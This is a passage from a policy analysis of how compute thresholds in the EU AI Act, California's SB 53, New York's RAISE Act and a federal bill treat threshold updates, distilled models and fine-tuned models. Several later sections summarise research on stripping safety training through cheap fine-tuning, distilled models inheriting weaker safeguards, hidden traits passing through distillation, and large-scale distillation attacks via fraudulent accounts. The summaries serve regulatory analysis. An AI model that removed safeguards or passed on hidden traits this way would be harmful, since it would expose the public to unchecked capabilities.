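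The number of covered developers will grow more slowly than the number of models. Epoch AI's 33 entries came from 12 developers, or about 2.75 each. At the same ratio, 81 models above 10^26 would mean about 30 developers, compared with the handful that probably exceed that level today. Many of the newcomers would have less than $500 million in revenue, which would put them in the lower tier in California, New York and Illinois. The EU has no such tier, so if 165 models passed 10^25, about 60 developers would have the full systemic-risk duties, minus any that didn't sell in Europe or won an exemption.

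### Who can move the thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds in their existing form were likely to fail. Hooker reasoned that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

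Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold should only be a filter, which is a good defence when it catches a model by mistake, but a dangerous model that it misses still gets no closer look. Ord points out that compute thresholds became important because there was no viable alternative. That is a reason to keep a threshold and to keep it up to date, though whether officials can update it depends on the law.

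Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission can raise or lower it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. The threshold was still 10^25 on 4 December 2026.

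California's Legislature can also raise or lower its thresholds. The Department of Technology's first annual recommendations are due at the start of 2027, and it appears not to have published any by 4 December 2026. The department could be working on its next review by the time legislators act on the first.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The regular review would determine only "whether an increase is warranted", and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule appeared. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary would still have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting the level. Hardware efficiency is a reason to raise the threshold, because smaller firms can then reach it. Algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower it,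 because dangerous models then need less compute. An Under Secretary who concluded that the second effect was larger could only leave the threshold unchanged.

### What happens when the line moves

Neither raising nor lowering a threshold would sort developers correctly, because they differ in efficiency. Epoch AI uses the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Suppose four developers have these figures, with the leader's methods as the standard:

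| Developer | Training compute | Efficiency relative to the leader | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10^27 | 1 | 10^27 |
| Efficient rival | 8 × 10^25 | 5 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Follower | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Startup | 2 × 10^25 | 1 | 2 × 10^25 |

A threshold of 10^26 covers the leader and the follower but exempts the efficient rival, which has a stronger model than the follower. Raising it to 5 × 10^26 exempts the follower too. Lowering it to 5 × 10^25 covers all three. No compute threshold covers the leader and the rival but exempts the follower, because the follower used more compute than the rival.

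Moving the threshold also changes how soon an exempt developer can match a covered one. Epoch AI's largest known training run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. The formula at the start of this section gives the time before a rival could match a model of that size without crossing the line:

| Threshold | At 3-fold a year | At 6-fold a year | At 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised to 3 × 10^26 | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
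| Kept at 10^26 | 18 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Lowered to 3 × 10^25 | 31 months | 19 months | 12 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, tripling the threshold brings that compute under it a year sooner. By the time a rival matches the leader's model, the leader will usually have released a better one. How much that helps the leader depends on how many customers are satisfied with last year's capabilities.

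Lawmakers have to decide whether the threshold should track a fixed capability or the frontier. To keep covering the same capability, they would have to divide the threshold every year by g, the factor by which the compute needed falls annually. If g is three, a threshold of 10^26 would become about 10^25 after two years, and the smallest covered training runs would cost only a few million dollars. To keep covering only models near the frontier, they would have to multiply the threshold by about five every year. It would then reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years, more than 200 times as high as under the first policy.

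The risk of misuse is a reason to tie the threshold to a fixed level of capability, since a model that can help make a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. Barnett (2026) makes this argument in *The Closing Window* about a much stricter system, in which governments would prohibit training above a threshold. He writes that the threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it, and that with enough progress a single consumer graphics chip might suffice, at which point no threshold would work. Concern about burdens on small firms is a reason to tie the threshold to the frontier instead, although that would exempt more and more models as dangerous as those that prompted the law.

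Lowering a threshold burdens small firms less when the duties just above it are light. If California reduced its compute threshold to 3 × 10^25 operations and kept the $500 million revenue test, a small developer above the new threshold would have only the lower tier's duties, while an efficient rival with revenue above $500 million would have the full duties. Only the startup in the example would be exempt.

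A similar cut would burden developers much more in the EU, because every systemic-risk model has the same duties. But the Commission can already designate an efficient model below the threshold based on its capabilities, if it learns of the model. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, includes no equivalent power for general-purpose models below 10^26 operations. A developer that matched the leading models using 8 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the bill until it trained a larger model or Congress changed the law.

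## How distilled models are treated

Better methods eventually spread to every developer, but distillation lets a rival benefit directly from one covered developer's training run. The rival trains its model on the answers of the covered developer's stronger model, and most of the compute used to train that model is not counted in the rival's total.

### From teacher to student

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. For example, a company that wants a small model to solve chemistry problems might send the teacher a large number of problems and get back worked solutions. It would discard the wrong or unclear ones and train the student on the rest, adjusting the student's parameters to make the teacher's wording more probable.

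For each token in the teacher's answer, the student's error is

loss = −ln q(x)

where q(x) is the probability that the student gave to that token, x. A developer that runs the teacher on its own computers can do better, because it can read the probability that the teacher gave to every possible token. The error then becomes

loss = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gave "acid" 60% and "salt" 30% and then produced "acid", the text alone shows only "acid". The probabilities also show that "salt" was a reasonable choice, so the student learns more from each token.

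The student model learns how the teacher model works through the kinds of problems the company asked about, but it never receives the teacher's parameters. It may stay weak on everything else, and a small student also has less room to store facts.

Toner (2026) told the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee that major AI companies routinely distil their own best models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way. A rival distilling someone else's model usually has to buy access and sees only the text the model produces. Companies selling access commonly forbid customers to train competing models on that text.

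In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The claim is based on Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic competes with all three developers.

### What a student costs in compute

Suppose the teacher has 500 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 70 trillion tokens. A rival pre-trains a student with 30 billion parameters on ordinary text. It also buys 20 million of the teacher's answers, each 5,000 tokens long, keeps the best tenth and trains the student on them in three passes.

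| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 500 billion × 70 trillion | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating the teacher's answers | 2 × 500 billion × 100 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Training the student on the best tenth | 6 × 30 billion × 10 billion × 3 | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Student's total, without the teacher's training | | 1.9 × 10^24 |

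Training the student takes less than 1% as much compute as training the teacher, and the two steps that involve the teacher's answers take about 0.05% as much. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the teacher cost about $147 million to train and the student about $1.3 million. If the teacher's developer charged $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost another $1 million.

Anthropic's figures would fit a budget of this size. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled 16 billion tokens, somewhat more than the 10 billion the rival keeps in this example.

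### How close students come to their teachers

A distilled model trained with little compute matters to a safety law only if it is capable. I think DeepSeek has published the clearest test of whether such models are capable.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, further trained open models from other companies on about 800,000 samples produced with its reasoning model, R1. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and the distilled model scored 62.1%.

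DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter starting model by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers. That version scored 47.0% on the mathematics test, about 25 points below the version trained on R1's answers. But these are the developer's own figures, on tests with answers that are easy to check. DeepSeek also had R1's full reasoning, which a rival buying access to a closed model often can't see.

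Older experiments give a rough idea of how much compute distillation saves. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that a developer can match or even beat a teacher model with up to about ten times less compute. The estimate rests partly on students such as TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a smaller model doesn't necessarily perform as well. In the paper's like-for-like comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a reduction of only 2.5 times.

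The size of the saving from distillation may not change whether a model falls below California's threshold. If a capability takes 2.1 × 10^26 operations without distillation, a 2.5-fold saving reduces that to 8.4 × 10^25 and a tenfold saving to 2.1 × 10^25, both below California's threshold and above the EU's.

### Whether safety carries over

Maldonado (2026) warns in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that a distilled model may inherit a frontier system's capabilities without its protections. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, where they found that DeepSeek's distilled models did worse on safety tests than the safety-trained models they started from. A likely reason is that worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems contain few refusals, so training on them makes the model refuse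 less often.

Distillation can transfer traits that no one chose to transfer. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a student, a copy of the original model, on those numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models.

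A laboratory that distills its own model might pass on hidden faults along with good behavior. A rival that distills the same model into a different base model probably gets neither this way and has to do the safety training again, though no law requires this if the rival is exempt from the safety mandates.

### What the EU counts

Before the European Commission issued its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that the AI Act did not address distillation. The guidelines settled the main question, which was whether the teacher model's compute counts toward the distilled model's total. They count the compute used to generate the teacher's private answers but not the compute used to train the teacher.

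In the example, the student's official total is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the EU's threshold. If the rival used a public collection of the teacher's answers, the total would not even include the compute used to generate them.

Excluding the teacher's training fits poorly with the Commission's general rule that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities should count, since the teacher's training plainly contributed. It also leads to very different totals for similar projects. A developer that makes a small model by cutting down the teacher's own parameters has to add the 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP that produced them, while one that trains a small model on the teacher's answers doesn't. But counting the teacher's training would create the opposite problem, because a tiny chemistry model would then have the same total as the much larger model that helped train it.

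Counting the generation step matters for large-scale distillation. If a laboratory had the teacher write all 10 trillion tokens of the student's pre-training data, generation alone would take 10^25 FLOP, and the student's own training would push the total over the threshold. A rival buying that much text at $10 per million tokens would pay $100 million, so the rule mostly affects laboratories that distil their own models.

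A rival would also struggle to calculate its total, because it has to estimate the size of a teacher whose developer keeps the size secret. An error in that estimate hardly matters in the example. If the teacher were ten times larger than the rival thought, the student's total would be only 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Whether California's words reach a student

Of later modifications, SB 53 counts only those a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A student with its own parameters is a new model, and training it leaves the teacher unchanged, so on an ordinary reading the student's count starts from zero. The student in the example used about a fiftieth of California's threshold, whether or not the count includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers.

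The argument for coverage is stronger when a developer builds the student from a cut-down copy of the teacher, because the developer has then modified a preceding model. Lawyers seem to consider the question open. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to assess whether distillation could count as a "substantial modification" under New York or California law, though the firm wrote this while New York still had a clause on distillation.

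The gap also affects covered developers. A large frontier developer's framework, transparency reports and incident reports all concern its frontier models. If it distils a model trained with more than 10^26 operations into one trained with far fewer, the distilled model is probably not a frontier model. The developer could then release it without a transparency report, even if it is the cheap version most customers use.

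Pistillo and Villalobos describe a more deliberate version, in which a developer trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student. The company would still have duties in California, because training the teacher makes it a frontier developer. A large developer would also need a framework for the teacher and would have to send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using it internally. In the EU, the duties depend on putting a model on the market, so a teacher kept in-house might not be covered.

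The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would not reach a student model below its compute threshold either. Other federal measures treat distillation as theft, and aim to protect the teacher model's owner rather than to make the student safe. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Maldonado supports with changes to protect legitimate research, targets the large-scale extraction of American models' abilities. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a 2026 federal memorandum also addresses such attacks, while accepting that distillation has legitimate uses.

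### New York's deleted clause

In 2025, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, which was meant to cover distilled models directly. *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, a LessWrong forum post from the time, called the bill's treatment of distillation the biggest difference from earlier bills in the style of SB 1047.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) classified models that passed its compute and spending thresholds as frontier models. It also included any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to one of these, if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

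Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that the clause was meant to make the law apply to companies like DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models through distillation. The clause's wording would have made that difficult.

- The teacher had to have taken more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, but Epoch AI's highest estimate for any OpenAI model up to mid-2025 was 6.4 × 10^25.
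- The student had to cost more than $5 million, counting only the final training run. DeepSeek put the final run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, just over the floor. The $1.3 million student in the example would fall well under it.
- The duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. At $5.6 million each, DeepSeek would have needed 18 of them.

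The clause would have worked much better on the leading laboratories. A company that had already spent $100 million on frontier models would have had the same duties for any distilled model above the $5 million floor, including writing a safety protocol and not releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In December 2025, Lapowsky reported that Governor Hochul wanted to replace the whole text with California's, which had no such clause. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources said. That seems overstated, since the clause was unlikely to reach DeepSeek anyway. New York did give up coverage of the leading laboratories' smaller models.

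The March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* confirms. Hochul had signed the clause into law a little over three months earlier.

Hochul appears to have given no reason specific to distillation. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She also wanted New York to match California and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). One of Lapowsky's sources suspected that she feared a super PAC backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Her spokesperson denied that campaign money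 affected her decisions.

The AI Alliance (2025), an opponent that represents open-source developers, told legislators that startups would lose access to open models if obligations applied to AI derived from frontier models. On its campaign page, the group added that an open-source developer would have to assess the risks of every smaller model distilled from its own.

The bill placed the duties for a student model on whoever trained it. But the teacher's developer still had to test whether its model could be used to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This is difficult to test for an open model that anyone can download, so the Alliance's complaint about the requirement was fair.

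### Proposals for covering students

Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student takes. They also propose dividing the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces compute. With their figure of ten, the thresholds for distilled models would be 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

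Both would cover the example student in the EU, but only the rule based on the teacher would cover it in the United States. That rule, however, applies to students of any size. A team of six built Microsoft's Orca, a 13-billion-parameter student of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If its teacher had been above the threshold, the team would have had a frontier laboratory's obligations. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their approach would be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. That count supports the lower threshold, but it is little evidence that a rule ignoring the student's size would be manageable. They also concede that cheap distillation could greatly increase the number of developers.

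A compute-cost floor like New York's $5 million would protect small teams, but it has to be low enough to cover serious rivals. At 2024 prices, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 operations, nearly four times what the example student model needs. As chips get cheaper, the same floor exempts larger student models.

Officials would also have to find out where a student's training data came from. The best evidence is in the rival developer's records and the teacher's logs, and neither company has much reason to publish them. AI-written text is common online, so a developer could train on a covered model's answers without meaning to. New York's definition covered only supervised learning, so a developer could have avoided it by using the teacher to grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning. It also required the student to be smaller than the teacher, which is hard to establish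 when both sizes are secret.

Enforcement against foreign developers is harder still. The RAISE Act applies to models that operate even partly in New York, so it could cover a Chinese model running on a server there. But a developer with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore a fine. IAPS argues that the federal response should link distillation attacks to export controls on advanced chips, which these developers need to use what they copy. That would put more pressure on them than a state penalty, though it would not affect domestic rivals.

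These difficulties are much smaller for a covered developer's own student models. The company knows which teacher it used, already has compliance staff and is under the regulator's jurisdiction. Lawmakers could require its framework and transparency reports to cover any model it distils from a frontier model, above a modest compute floor, without tracing anyone else's data. New York's original clause came close to doing this, although its supporters were mostly thinking about DeepSeek.

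## How fine-tuned and modified models are treated

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model changes its parameters slightly and gets most of the original's ability for a small share of the compute. Lawmakers must decide whether the original training run counts toward the fine-tuning company's compute, and which company is responsible for the modified model.

### The EU's one-third rule

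The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. According to its preamble, modifying a model can create a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

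If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for a modification is a third of that, 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning typically uses under 1% of pre-training compute, and sometimes under 0.01%. For this model, 1% is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $210,000, and 0.01% is about $2,100. Even at 1%, fine-tuning would use only about a thirty-third of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

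A modifier adjusting all of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters would have to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same extra data takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters. Under a fixed threshold, a company modifying a large model would have become a provider after much smaller changes than a company modifying a small one.

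Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it isn't.

The fixed thresholds can be far lower than those based on the original model's actual training compute. The modifier in the example would reach the fixed threshold with a third as much compute. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would drop from 1.5 × 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An original model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP is not presumed to pose systemic risk, so its threshold would drop from 3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would exceed that. Modifiers therefore have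 good reason to estimate the original model's training compute, which is fairly easy if its developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data.

A modifier's duties depend on whether the original model is a systemic-risk model. If it isn't, the modifier's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. If it is, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the duties for significant modifications are limited to documenting the changes, but under the guidelines that holds only when the original model isn't a systemic-risk model.

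The one-third threshold applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. The original developer's later changes count as part of the existing model, however large they are, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, it can be unclear who made the change. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the parameters.

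### A gap between two developers

The one-third rule leaves a small gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. A single company that did all of this training would have a systemic-risk model. But the first company stayed below the threshold, and the second added only 31% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider.

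If the second company had added 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have become a provider. The guidelines count the compute used to train any parameters a developer starts from, so its total would have been 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and it would have had all the systemic-risk duties. The gap exists only for original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The one-third rule is only an indicator, so the Commission can depart from it in individual cases.

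The Commission's guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, and its FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened".

That forecast is sound for ordinary fine-tuning but less certain for reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, leading developers' post-training compute was on course to match their pre-training compute. A company that trained someone else's open model as heavily would be well past the one-third threshold. If the original model is below the systemic-risk class, though, the guidelines count only compute that directly changes the parameters. This would apparently exclude the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning,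 which can be most of the total.

### Two readings of California's law

SB 53 has no separate rule for people who modify existing models, so whether it covers them depends on two definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. The computing power counted toward the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model includes both the original training run and later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" that much computing power.

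Suppose one company trains an open model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a retailer fine-tunes it for customer service with 10^22.

On the broad reading, the retailer is a frontier developer because the compute total includes the original run, and the definition doesn't require the preceding model to be the developer's own. The fine-tuned model's total is therefore just over 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the retailer had more than $500 million in revenue, it would have all the upper tier's duties.

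On the narrow reading, the retailer doesn't meet the definition, because it has used only 10^22 operations itself, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. If another company's compute counted as the retailer's, the words "the person has used" would add almost nothing, since anyone who had finished training a frontier model would already meet the condition. Courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect.

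The narrow reading seems stronger to me, and the legislature's instructions for revising the law also support it. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend changes that keep the term "frontier developer" for those "themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and must aim for definitions that people can apply before training and that outsiders can check. A retailer couldn't apply the broad reading to a model whose developer kept its compute secret.

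But under the narrow reading, a model can pass 10^26 operations without any developer being covered. If one company uses 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 1.5 × 10^25, the finished model took 1.05 × 10^26. Only the broad reading would cover the second company, which did a seventh of the work. Two companies in the same group could also deliberately split a run, using 6 × 10^25 operations each, because SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together but has no similar rule for their compute. A court might treat them as one developer, but the Attorney General would have to persuade it.

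### What lawyers and officials have said

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asked whether a company that fine-tunes an open model must count the compute used to train the original, and concluded that the statute "seems to say yes". His example was Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned one for customer service. Neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily check, because Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute. Curl did not discuss the statute's phrase "the person has used".

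Curl also noted that under the opposite rule, companies like Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which sell AI products for coding, legal work and conversation, could deploy fine-tuned models near the frontier with little oversight. He proposed counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exempt Airbnb, but officials would have to define "substantial", and it might be hard to decide whether an application company like Cursor qualifies.

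Glassman's law-firm article *California's SB 53* describes the law even more broadly, as targeting any company with over $500 million in revenue that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys" a frontier model. The law's definitions don't cover a company that only deploys a model, since it hasn't trained one. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes California's compute count as cumulative without addressing whether it combines compute used by two companies.

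No California official appears to have settled the question by 4 December 2026. For its first report, the Department of Technology took comments on the definitions until 1 June. Only the Legislature can change the definition, though Curl assumed that the department could do so itself.

New York will have the same problem when its law takes effect because, as Cooley notes, it copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. The federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), counts computing power similarly, but the text from Rep. Trahan's office defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets" the threshold. Because this definition omits California's reference to the computing power the person has used, the broad reading would be more likely to prevail.

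### SB 1047's separate line

California's vetoed bill would have made a company responsible for any covered model it fine-tuned using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that much compute cost about $21 million, so the dollar test would hardly have mattered at first. As chips got cheaper, it would have become the stricter test within a few years.

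The bill called a model produced by smaller changes a "covered model derivative". Pistillo and Villalobos explain that the term also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that these derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill therefore made someone responsible for every version of a covered model, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's one-third rule clearly does.

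The fine-tuning threshold had two weaknesses. It applied only if the original was already a covered model, so a company could apparently have started from a model trained with 10^25 operations and added a great deal of compute without its fine-tuning counting. It was also fixed until a state agency changed it, so it equalled 30% of the compute used to train a model at 10^26 operations but only 6% for one at 5 × 10^26.

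The table shows how much compute a modifier could use before it became responsible for the model under each rule.

| Rule | Original model took 3 × 10^25 | Original model took 1.2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| SB 53, broad reading | 7 × 10^25 | None |
| SB 53, narrow reading | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| SB 1047 | No fine-tuning line | 3 × 10^25, if it cost over $10 million |
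| For comparison: fine-tuning at 1% | 3 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower line, at 15% of the original compute, based on the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model. Only fine-tuning above the line would count toward the legal threshold. Using a published scaling law, they calculated that a 2% fall in test loss, about the smallest that stands out from random variation, takes 14.4% more compute. Their calculation assumes that the extra training resembles pre-training on general data, which most fine-tuning doesn't.

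### What small modifications can do

Pistillo and Villalobos compared three families of fine-tuned models with their originals. In every case, fine-tuning used less than 10% as much compute as the original training, and it could substantially improve results on narrow tasks such as mathematics. They accept the common view that fine-tuning rarely creates new general abilities, but they cite a technique that greatly improved performance on a range of tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

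DeepSeek made its distilled 32-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Epoch AI's figure for a larger Qwen model suggests that training the original took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 800,000 fine-tuning samples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them three times, the fine-tuning took about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.07% of that. It would have needed about 500 times as much compute to reach the EU's threshold for modified models. The fine-tuned model came within about seven points of DeepSeek's R1 on a competition mathematics test.

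Small modifications can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, though by less. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, spent under $200 fine-tuning an open Meta model, which then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities.

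Those models are now old. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can screen their data and test the results, but nobody can do that for a model whose parameters are already public. Removing refusals doesn't give a model new abilities, so the danger depends on what the original could do and is most serious for the most capable open models.

A compute threshold can't detect the removal of a model's safeguards. The Commission's underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and stripping the safeguards from a systemic-risk model might well meet it. But a $200 modification would use tens of thousands of times less compute than the one-third threshold, so in practice the modifier would have no duties unless the Commission made an exception.

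### Who should carry the duty

One reason to hold the original developer responsible for modified versions of its model is that there are too many for a regulator to examine. At the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama. Meta could instead test once, before release, how easily Llama's safeguards could be removed. The original developer also knows the model best, and the research above makes the loss of safeguards foreseeable.

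SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for "modification", and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from deployment. A developer releasing an open frontier model would therefore have trouble arguing that its risk assessment could ignore what others might do to the model. But SB 53 doesn't require the developer to reduce that risk to any particular level.

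The argument for holding the modifier responsible is that it has more control. It chooses the new data, knows what the product is for and profits from it, while the original developer can't see or undo changes to a model that someone has downloaded. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* warns against requiring developers "to micromanage the downstream uses of models", which it says would stifle innovation and conflict with open-source principles. A developer that was responsible for every later version might stop publishing its parameters. The Commission's guidelines reflect part of this argument, moving the duty to the modifier after a large change because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the change's effect on systemic risk.

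By that reasoning, the original provider should foresee the effects of small changes, including those that remove safeguards. It would have to test its model against likely modifications before release, and a company that later used an enormous amount of compute to modify the model would have to assess it again. This division seems fair, provided regulators enforce both duties.

The EU also allows a developer to transfer all its duties by contract. If the developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider, even if it has changed nothing. A small software firm could then have all the duties for a systemic-risk model that it didn't train and may not be able to test. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari have modelled how such a transfer changes what each firm spends on safety, and the effect depends on how the two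 firms share the revenue.

Anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards should be responsible regardless of how much compute they used, because the original developer can make removal harder but can't prevent it. Lawmakers could impose that duty without a compute threshold. Enforcing it would be difficult, since the person responsible may be an anonymous user who spent $200 and uploaded the result.

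## What partial coverage does to competition

A developer that stays below a threshold, however it does so, avoids safety costs that its covered competitors must pay. How many customers it wins as a result depends on the size of those costs and on how much worse its model is than theirs.

### Two covered developers and an exempt rival

Suppose developers A and B sell equally good models by yearly subscription. Each spends $200 a year per customer, including a share of training costs, and competition keeps their prices at cost. Careful safety work would cost another $10 per customer.

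If only A does the safety work, it has to charge $210 for something B sells for $200, and its customers leave. B faces the same choice, so neither does the work. If a mandate covers both, both charge $210, neither can win customers by skimping, and everyone pays 5% more for a safer product. In practice, some customers would stay despite a 5% price difference, so a developer that did the work alone would lose some of its business rather than all of it.

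Now add an exempt rival whose model is six months behind. It charges $180, because a smaller model costs less to train and run. Customers differ in how much they care about having the best model. Assume that the value they put on each month of extra progress ranges evenly from nothing to $20 a year. A customer buys from the rival only if

price difference > months of lag × value of a month

Before the mandate, the leading developer charges $20 more than its rival. Customers who value each month of its six-month lead at less than $3.33, one in six, buy from the rival. The mandate widens the price difference to $30, which raises the cut-off to $5 a month and the rival's share to a quarter, so one customer in twelve switches to the rival.

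The rival could also raise its own price by $10, keep the customers it already had and earn $10 more on each. The exemption benefits the rival either way, but a regulator who looked only at market shares could miss the gain from a higher price.

Customers who do switch to the rival get a product that no one has to test. The rival's model is as capable as A's was six months earlier, so it needs safeguards now if A's needed them then.

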